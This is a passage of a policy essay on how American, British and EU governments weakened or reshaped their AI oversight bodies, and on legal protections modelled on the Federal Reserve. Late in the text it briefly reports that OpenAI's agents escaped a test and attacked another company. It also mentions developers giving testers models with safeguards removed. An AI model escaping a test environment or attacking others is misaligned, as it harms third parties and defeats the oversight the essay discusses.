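Employees could also still resign. The listing lets them sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day and most of the rest within about six months, so many will soon be rich enough to leave on principle, whether they think the company is too reckless or too cautious. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs, computers and a licence to the technology. Anthropic's directors would be in a stronger position if no partner could offer its staff all three. Whether a partner can depends on commercial contracts, which the company's managers negotiate.

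## How elections and budgets weaken public AI bodies

A government AI institute depends on a president or minister who can change its instructions and on a legislature that approves its budget, and both have elections to think about. It has no investors and nothing to sell, so the commercial pressures on a company's safety committee barely affect it. If the institute finds that a popular model is dangerous, the minister must act against a successful company or explain publicly why not. The accident that the finding might prevent could be years away, when someone else is in office. A newly elected government also has little reason to protect a body that its opponents set up.

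Voters can reverse that incentive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Elections make a public body's position unstable, so a body weakened after one election may regain strength after the next.

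Governments can weaken a public body with six main instruments, which differ in who controls them and in how much of the body survives.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | The president alone | Any body or rule with another legal basis |
| Dismissing a leader, or leaving the post empty | Usually the president or a minister | The staff, the budget and the written mandate |
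| Changing the mandate or the name | Whoever created the body | The staff, and often much of the work |
| Cutting or delaying the money | The legislature, often at the government's request | The mandate, with fewer people to carry it out |
| Freezing hiring | The government | The existing staff, until they leave |
| Postponing the date a law applies | The legislature | The law and the body that will enforce it |

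The United States has used or threatened to use the first five on its AI institute since January 2025. The European Union used the sixth in 2026.

### Revoking the order but keeping the institute

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without one. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, to write testing guidelines.

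Two days later the department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Congress had not passed a law to create it, and it could not require companies to provide models for testing. Its tests depended on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous executive order" on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the companies' duty to report. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it separately, although much of its early work had come from the order.

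The revocation was a legitimate correction under the four conditions applied to other bodies. Trump had told voters he would do it, he was entitled to do it, his reason concerned the order's purpose, and Congress could have put the same duties into law if it disagreed. Biden had used an executive order, which worked quickly but was easy to undo. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within three weeks of the revocation.

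### Two new names

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that censorship and regulation had long been presented as national security measures. According to SSTI, an organisation that follows science and innovation policy, CAISI was instructed to serve as industry's main government contact for testing and research, help write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers.

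*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this renaming as more than cosmetic and links it to a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. The centre's stated tasks support this view. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, looks for back doors in adversaries' models, and represents the country abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

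The last task conflicts with the others, because a finding that an American model is dangerous gives foreign regulators a reason to impose the restrictions that CAISI is supposed to resist. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety. Congress split the commission up in 1974, partly because critics thought that promotion had weakened regulation. CAISI regulates nobody, so its conflict is milder, but the conflict still affects which results the centre's superiors will want published.

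A consortium of companies and universities that advised the institute lost the word "safety" from its name in May 2026. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, though NIST had published no record of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Three of its six new working groups still cover risks and impacts, bias in generative tools, and chemical and biological security, so the consortium kept more of its safety work than the new name suggests.

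On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports. The centre was then renamed for the second time, probably because of that order. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but kept essentially the same tasks.

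### Directors who did not stay

Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within days. Officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

Keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with the conflict of interest and done less harm than removing him. The concern was reasonable, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and those of its competitors, and a director who has recently worked for one of these companies may favour it or appear to. But most people who can judge the most capable models have worked for a company that builds them. The Commerce Department had accepted this in 2024, when it made Paul Christiano, formerly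 of OpenAI and a trustee of Anthropic's trust, the institute's head of AI safety.

The administration did not publicly explain why it removed Burns, and he had no way to contest its reasons. Based on one newspaper's report, his removal looks more like an override than a correction. He had not had time to make any findings for it to overturn, but his successors learned that they could lose the job because of the White House's opinion of a company.

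Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over CAISI that month and left in July. The Commerce Department told reporters that he was resigning, and an official said that everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his departure does not suggest a quarrel, but the department filled the post with one temporary director and then replaced him with another.

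The second acting head was Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, who still held the post in November. The centre accounts for roughly 0.5% of NIST's budget of about $1.85 billion. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, an overloaded superior ends up approving what others propose. An acting head who also runs NIST will struggle to give the centre much attention. He is also badly placed to defend it, because the officials he would have to oppose decide the rest of his budget too.

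### Ten million dollars a year

Congress has never cut the centre's funding. The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The first of those three years fell under Biden, so the 2024 election cannot explain why the centre has so little money.

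Suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, a hypothetical figure that is modest for this field. The centre's whole budget would then pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 gave the centre seventeen tasks, so its budget averages less than $600,000 a year per task.

The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million for work through the centre. Because the $10 million is a maximum, a commerce secretary who wanted the centre to do less could spend less on it and still follow the statement.

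The administration has asked for deep cuts across NIST. For 2026 it requested $325 million less than the year before and complained that NIST had funded teaching materials on a "radical climate agenda", MeriTalk reported. For 2027 it requested a cut of $993 million, more than half the agency's budget, and again cited climate programmes, along with diversity initiatives, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Neither complaint was about AI testing, but such a cut could still have ruined the centre, which relies on NIST for its administration and much of its expertise.

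Congress rejected the first request. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* describes the bill that did this, which had support from members of both parties and raised NIST's funding. But lawmakers published it in January 2026, more than three months into the financial year it funded. On 12 November 2026, six weeks into the 2027 financial year, the equivalent bill for that year was still a committee draft in the Senate (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

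When Congress is late passing a budget, it usually extends the previous year's spending for a few weeks or months and forbids agencies to start new projects. An agency with steady work can manage under those terms. The centre's field changes several times a year, so a late increase harms it more than it would harm a laboratory that calibrates clocks. This can happen without anyone intending it, and most of the delay comes from disputes over larger programmes.

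Hiring at CAISI seems to have stopped. In late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply, including for government jobs. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including cyber, chemical and biological risks, and agent security, and marked each "not hiring at this time". A flat budget already taken up by existing salaries is a likelier explanation than the general government hiring freeze Trump imposed in January 2025, which had ended before the invitation.

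In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test these models can earn far more at the companies that make them, and that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Part of the administration therefore wanted a larger centre, while its budget office proposed to halve the agency that houses it.

### Tests that the public cannot read

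The centre has not shrunk, judging by the number of tests it has run. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated earlier ones to fit its new instructions. Developers often give the centre versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure abilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

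The public sees much less of this work than it used to. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing research by November 2026, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The latest news item on the centre's site that November was an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

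Secrecy is defensible here because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers would help people who want to use it for that, and companies might not give a tester access to models without safeguards if it published everything. The government could address both concerns by publishing a short verdict and keeping the method classified. The centre cannot stop a model's release, so publishing results is its main way to put pressure on a company or a minister. If its superiors can keep every awkward result private, they can avoid that pressure without changing the results.

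### Oversight moves to the White House

The administration became more willing to intervene in AI during 2026, while the centre became less visible. In June, three days after Anthropic publicly released a model called Fable, the administration made the company withdraw it by threatening export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* gives the officials' account. Anthropic had let about 50 more organisations than agreed use Mythos, a related model with fewer safeguards, and Amazon had then reported a security flaw. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency had pressed for controls. Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, had been largely uninvolved until the government needed his power over exports.

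That account relies mainly on two unnamed officials, and a person close to Anthropic disputes parts of it. Even so, Trump used a power over releases that Biden's institute never had, which contradicts the idea that he simply wanted less oversight. But he had no independent body to decide when to use that power or to publish its evidence.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Trump's announcement did not mention the centre. The force has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on risks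 and on how the government learns of incidents. It is to recommend improvements under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The centre formally reports to the director of NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the former officials are right, the centre was clearly less independent in practice than its formal reporting line suggests, and nobody had to change a rule to bring this about.

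Some people expect the centre to gain from the arrangement, since officials near the president tend to get more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen. A formal order would at least have let Congress see who could instruct the staff and on what. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security issue draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

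*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This may produce more testing than the centre could carry out with $10 million. But it lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, and it leaves the centre's purpose unclear.

### The race to write the centre into law

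By early December 2026, no statute protected the centre, though several had been proposed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wrote a bill to make it permanent, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill offered $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody yet knew what the centre would require.

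By late November House Republicans were trying to pass an AI bill before their majority ended on 3 January 2027. The bill would establish the centre in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. That would be ten times the centre's present budget and somewhat more than Britain spends on its institute. Apart from any public benefit, the outgoing majority had a reason to hurry, because writing the statute would let it choose the centre's tasks, and the next majority would have to pass a repeal to remove them.

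Other members of Congress want a much stronger body. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the centre limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress gave the centre these powers while it had an acting director and an informal line to the White House, a president would have far more to gain from controlling it than now.

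### The British institute kept its money

British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the interior ministry. He also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with excluding bias and freedom of speech.

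The announcement came days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, mocked hand-wringing about safety. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Critics concluded that ministers were trying to please Washington, and the timing makes that plausible. The change of governing party in Britain does not explain the new name well, since the Conservatives founded the institute and Labour kept it after winning power in July 2024.

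The institute's funding barely changed after the renaming, and its testing continued. In 2025 it said it received £66 million a year. In November 2026 the Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million, close to the 2025 figure when converted to pounds. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the renaming, drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. It covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, but also political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, neither of which is a security risk in the ordinary sense.

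The institute therefore stopped working on bias and started working on crime, but the rest of its work and its budget stayed much the same. Its lack of a statutory basis is a more serious weakness. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would make the institute independent of ministers, but none had been passed when Rost wrote about it in 2026. Without such a law, a future minister could close the institute or take away its staff and work as easily as Kyle renamed it.

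### Postponing a rule in Europe

The European Union took longer to build its system and wrote it into law. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

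The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule that August. The Commission can demand documents from the models' makers, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Its AI Office supervises these models, while national authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most high-risk uses.

Delaying a rule is different from weakening the body that enforces it. Imagine an inspectorate with 40 inspectors and a law that starts 16 months late. The delay harms applicants whom a biased hiring program rejects in those months, but once the law starts, the inspectors can enforce all of it. If the law starts on time but the government cuts the inspectorate to four people, hardly anyone checks whether companies comply. The cut is harder for the public to notice than the delay because the text of the law hasn't changed.

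A delay can also help the enforcer. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready and that several countries had been slow to appoint their authorities. Enforcing the law without those standards would have led to arbitrary fines and probably a backlash. The extra months give the slow countries time to hire staff, if they use it.

The opposing argument is that companies had lobbied hard for more time and European leaders had begun to worry about falling behind the United States and China. The Commission could have postponed only the duties that depended on missing standards. A postponement also shows companies that European deadlines may move, and companies that prepared early paid for work their rivals could put off. A second delay would be much harder to defend as a technical necessity.

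Parliament and the member states' governments debated and passed the change, so it easily meets the conditions of openness, entitlement and contestability. Some of their reasons, though not all, related directly to the law's purpose. The change was a correction, and whether it was wise depends largely on the state of the national authorities in December 2027.

### How much the elections explain

Britain is the most useful comparison for the United States. The two countries' institutes dropped "safety" from their names and turned towards national security within four months of each other. Both countries had changed government in the previous year, but Britain had moved to the left and the United States to the right. Some of the American shift might therefore have happened under a Democratic president too, as models became better at hacking and officials began to see them as weapons. The comparison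 is weaker if the British government was copying the American one, which it may have been.

The 2024 election explains the end of Executive Order 14110, which Trump had promised, and probably the duty to oppose foreign regulation and the hostility to work on bias. It does not explain the $10 million budget, which Congress first set under Biden, or the difficulty of competing with AI companies' salaries. Burns's removal had more to do with a feud between the White House and one company than with the election. The silence since the summer of 2026 could be due to security, understaffing or a wish to avoid embarrassment, and only internal records would show which.

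The governments' best defence is that a body with a narrower remit may last longer. Engineers can measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but whether its answers are fair to conservatives or to minorities is partly a political question. An unelected institute that ruled on that fairness would make enemies at every change of government. A centre that keeps to demonstrable dangers is more likely to outlast the politicians who set it up. Every member of the committee supported Obernolte's bill, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats can agree on such a centre.

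The defence is weaker for dangers that nobody can demonstrate until they happen. Before July 2026, an official could reasonably have called it speculative that a company's agents might escape a test and attack another company. After OpenAI's agents did so, Obernolte cited the attack in Congress as proof that the centre's work was urgent. The centre's agent security team studies some of the behaviour that leads to such incidents, so the narrower mandate has not excluded the subject. But the team is not hiring, and Congress has not changed the budget that pays for it since the institute was new.

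## Legal and budgetary protections for public bodies

If Congress had written the American duty to report large training runs into law, Donald Trump would have needed both houses to repeal it. Legal and budgetary rules can also make most other methods of weakening a public body slower or harder to use. No single rule protects against all of them, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court took one of the best-known protections away from almost every American regulator.

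### Six protections and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has some version of all six main protections. It needs them because cutting interest rates before an election tends to bring growth before the vote and inflation after it. An AI regulator would face the same timing problem.

| Protection | What it makes harder | The Federal Reserve's version | What it leaves possible |
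|---|---|---|---|
| Founding by statute | Closing or remaking the body by order | Congress created it in 1913 and restructured it in 1933 and 1935 | A new statute, or a refusal to fund the old one |
| A board with staggered terms | Changing policy by replacing one person | Seven governors with 14-year terms | Waiting, or pressing members to resign |
| For-cause removal | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | The president needs a "cause" | Finding a pretext |
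| Multi-year or fee-based funding | Annual cuts and late budgets | Interest on the securities it owns | Appointing a leader who won't spend the money |
| A duty to publish | Burying results | Minutes and votes on interest rates | Publishing very little of substance |
| Parallel bodies | Silencing all oversight at once | Twelve regional banks, which share in decisions on rates | Pressing all of them, or overriding them by law |

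The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so one seat falls vacant every two years. A president can fill two in a four-year term and needs eight years to choose a majority, unless governors leave early. The chair changes more often. Trump, who wants lower interest rates, replaced Jerome Powell with Kevin Warsh in May 2026, but the bank raised rates in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. An analyst quoted in the article thinks Trump blames a hostile board for limiting what Warsh can do. The American AI centre has one director instead of a board, and it lost two directors between April and July.

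Protected funding is a weak safeguard if the agency's leader is not also protected from political removal. Congress financed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's earnings so that later lawmakers could not underfund it through the annual budget. In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's acting head of the bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding that summer.

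Funding a regulator through fees can make it dependent on the companies it oversees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, though Congress still decides what it may spend. If five AI developers funded a regulator with a budget of $100 million, each would pay $20 million on average, and a developer that could withhold its share could use that power to influence the regulator. A compulsory fee set by a formula removes that threat. If the formula were based on revenue, however, the regulator would collect more when the companies earned more.

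A duty to publish would probably matter most for the American AI centre, because it had stopped publishing research by November 2026. A law could require the centre to publish a short verdict on each model within a set time, say 30 days after the model's release. Ministers could still soften the verdict, but Congress would know if the centre had not published one.

Having several bodies do similar work protects the work more than it protects any one of them. Britain's institute tests many of the same models as the American one, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents from the models' makers, so others may still reach a finding that an American official suppresses. State officials do not answer to the president either, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Congress could still override state law, although in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules.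 No single government would control a new international body, but members could stop paying or leave, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump cited an accusation that Cook had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the bank. Cook denies it, and Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* mentions a Reuters report that other documents from one of the purchases described the property as a vacation home.

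The Supreme Court voted five to four in June 2026 to keep her in office while her case continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a president must tell a governor what the evidence is and let her answer it before dismissing her. Courts can then review whether the reason passes a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. For Roberts, the main question is whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit or the president merely wants someone "more congenial". He added that if any past mistake could justify a dismissal, governors would keep that risk in mind when they voted.

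Trump made a new attempt to remove Lisa Cook in October, using a committee made up of his chief economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook declined to appear before the committee and called the outcome predetermined. The closed hearing is set for 14 December, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The strongest removal protection in American government has kept her in post for more than 15 months and forced the president to argue his case in court. But he is still trying to remove her, and a governor without good lawyers might have resigned.

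### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Most other American regulators lost their protection from dismissal on the day the Court upheld Cook's. They had relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, because they disagreed about policy, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had let presidents dismiss executive officials, in that case a postmaster, at will. In *Humphrey's Executor*, it held that the FTC was different because its work mostly resembled that of a court or a legislature.

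The Supreme Court gradually moved away from that reasoning. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld protection for a special prosecutor but conceded that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) it rejected a double layer of protection, in which members of an accounting board could be dismissed only for cause, by commissioners who were themselves protected. *Seila Law* (2020) ended protection for agencies with a single head, including the consumer bureau. In May 2025 the Court let Trump's dismissals at two multi-member boards take effect while the officials' lawsuits continued.

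The U.S. Supreme Court completed the process in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He gave none of the reasons listed in the statute and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame, and that a president cannot answer for officials he cannot dismiss. He cited a 1789 decision by the First Congress about the earliest government departments. He wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them, and sues for penalties.

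In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders' views on it varied, and that the majority was unsettling more than a century of law and practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will.

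The Federal Reserve kept its protection because Roberts placed it in the tradition of two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a conflict between the two rulings and asked in her Cook dissent, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" (quoted by Talking Points Memo). Justice Elena Kagan had already called an earlier version of the exception a "puzzle", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025). Brookings suspects that the majority simply judged political control of interest rates to be too dangerous.

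Even if that is the real reason, arguing that political control of AI safety is dangerous too would probably fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for a precedent from the founding era before allowing another exception, and AI oversight has no obvious one. Congress also could not rely on putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve to protect it, because Roberts declined in a footnote to extend the exception to new powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy".

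### What Congress can still offer an AI regulator

A regulator that could block a model's release would write rules for companies, decide whether they had complied and punish violations. Roberts called all of these executive powers, so a president could dismiss the regulator's commissioners for refusing to approve a favoured company's model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices expected even the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lose their protection from dismissal.

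According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has several weaker tools. It can require Senate consent to appointments, set procedures an agency must follow before it acts, or require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. These rules limit what new commissioners can do, but they do not keep the old ones in office.

The effect of a quorum or supermajority rule depends on what happens when the agency cannot act. Imagine a five-member commission that needs four votes to act and can have at most three members from the president's party. If the president dismisses the two opponents and leaves their seats empty, the commission cannot decide anything. If companies need a licence before they release a model, releases stop, and the industry will press the president to fill the seats. But if companies can release models unless the commission intervenes, it cannot stop any release.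 Such a rule therefore protects safety only where the law requires permission in advance, and there a political deadlock also delays safe models.

The Court also left open whether Congress can protect officials below the top rank from dismissal. Earlier judges had let Congress protect some of these "inferior officers", particularly those with limited duties and no power to make policy. A director who tests models and reports the results to the commerce secretary fits that description fairly well. If the exception survives, Congress could protect the head of the American AI centre more easily than the members of a powerful commission. With that protection, Collin Burns, who left within days because the White House objected to his former employer, could have insisted on a reason and perhaps a hearing.

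### Evidence that design matters

In a 2002 study, the political scientist David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the American government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed, contrary to the common belief that agencies never die. He used a statistical model to estimate an agency's risk of closing in a given year if it had survived until then. The risk rose when politicians hostile to the agency came to power. In later work he found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president, for example by placing them outside the cabinet departments or giving them a commission whose members serve fixed terms.

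Insulation may explain only part of why these agencies survive. Legislators take more trouble to protect an agency that has strong supporters, and those supporters would help it survive under any design. Lewis and William Howell also found that agencies created by presidents without legislation tended to be less insulated, so the effect of a statute is hard to separate from that of the other protections that usually come with it. Survival is also a low standard, because a testing centre can survive without publishing anything.

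Research on central banks measures what the protected bodies achieved as well as whether they lasted. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the banking laws of 72 countries on 16 features, including the governor's term, who sets policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. They compared the scores with inflation between 1950 and 1989. Rich countries with greater legal independence had lower inflation. Developing countries showed no such link, but their inflation was higher where governors changed often. Legal protection seems to help most where governments usually obey the law, although high inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, so it may partly explain the turnover.

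The economist Adam Posen offered a rival explanation for the pattern in rich countries. Where banks and other lenders are powerful and dislike inflation, they may obtain both an independent central bank and low inflation, and the law itself may add little. Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) partly addressed this problem by studying what happened after countries changed their laws. Inflation fell most where politicians faced moderate constraints. Reform had less effect where governments could ignore the law or were already so constrained that there was little to fix.

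A fixed term and a protected budget may not be enough to keep an official independent. Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, and Burns largely did so even though he had both protections. Historians disagree about how far he gave in to Nixon and how far he already agreed with him.

Central banks also differ from AI bodies in ways that make this evidence hard to transfer. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank's poor performance soon becomes clear. An AI regulator is harder to judge because an absence of accidents could reflect good regulation or luck. Central banks have the support of lenders who want them to be strict, whereas the best-organised followers of an AI regulator's work are companies that want to release products. The studies support giving public bodies legal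 protection, but they do not estimate how much it would help an AI institute.

### The bills to protect the American centre

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to give the US institute a basis in law, but none has succeeded. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate, 2024) | Establish the institute by statute | Approved in committee, expired in January 2025 |
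| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (House, 2024) | Establish a similar centre by statute | Approved in committee, expired in January 2025 |
| Jay Obernolte's bill (House, 2026) | Make the centre permanent, with $20 million a year | Approved unanimously in committee in June, not law |
| House Republicans' AI bill (2026) | Establish the centre, with $100 million a year for three years | Not law |
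| The SAFE AI Act and two other bills for a regulator (2026) | Let the government block dangerous models | Proposed, not law |

A statute with a three-year budget would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre, and it would reduce the damage from late annual budgets if Congress provided the money in advance. But authorising $100 million a year, as the House Republicans propose, usually sets only a ceiling, and a separate spending law has to provide the money, so their proposal offers less protection than it appears to. The three bills for a regulator would grant strong powers, but to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

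### Borrowing the design for companies

The Slaughter ruling applies to the federal government and does not prevent a company from protecting its own staff. In *What AI Labs Can Learn from Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, published in Lawfare, Caputo (2024) proposed that AI companies copy the Federal Reserve. His main example was OpenAI, whose Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided what to pass on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed its members, who rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board therefore relied on information from people chosen by the executive it was supposed to check.

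Caputo wanted board approval of the group's appointments, rules against arbitrary removal, and a fund for safety work that did not depend on the company's growth. A fund covering 100 people at $1 million each per year for five years would need $500 million, less than 1 per cent of one year's revenue for a company earning $70 billion annually.

He admits that protected staff would slow a company down and that outside regulation would still be necessary. He does not discuss the possibility that a company could abolish the whole team. Rules against removing individual staff without cause would not prevent this, and Microsoft got rid of its ethics team without having to accuse anyone of misconduct. A company that copied the Federal Reserve would also need a rule against abolishing the team and someone outside management with the right to enforce it, because otherwise the chief executive could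 end the protection at will.

### Who should decide what is safe

Roberts's argument that voters must know whom to blame is also the best version of the democratic objection to independent regulators. A commission that held back a model for a year might delay a useful medicine, and voters could not remove its members. Roberts adds that officials protected from the president usually become more dependent on Congress, so they do not escape politics.

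Defenders of independent agencies often argue that elected politicians can set the goal and leave experts to judge how to meet it. Britain does this with interest rates. The government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, the Bank of England decides what rates will achieve it, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Politicians still make the value judgement, and the public can see whether the experts have met the target.

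AI has no such number, and evaluators have not agreed on what makes a capability dangerous. A law requiring a regulator to approve only models that were "safe enough" would leave the regulator to decide the political question of how much risk to accept for how much benefit. The reply also fails in American constitutional law, because Roberts counts filling in vague statutory goals as executive power.

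Legislators could set more specific rules. For example, they might forbid the release of a model if it lets untrained people make a nerve agent more easily than they could with a search engine, and require the developer to prove that it does not. Experts can test a claim like that, at least roughly, but they would struggle to estimate a model's effect on employment or the chance that it one day escapes control. The case for independence is therefore strong for findings about what a model can do and much weaker for the decision to allow its release, because elected politicians have a good claim to make that final decision.

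### Protecting a body that only tests

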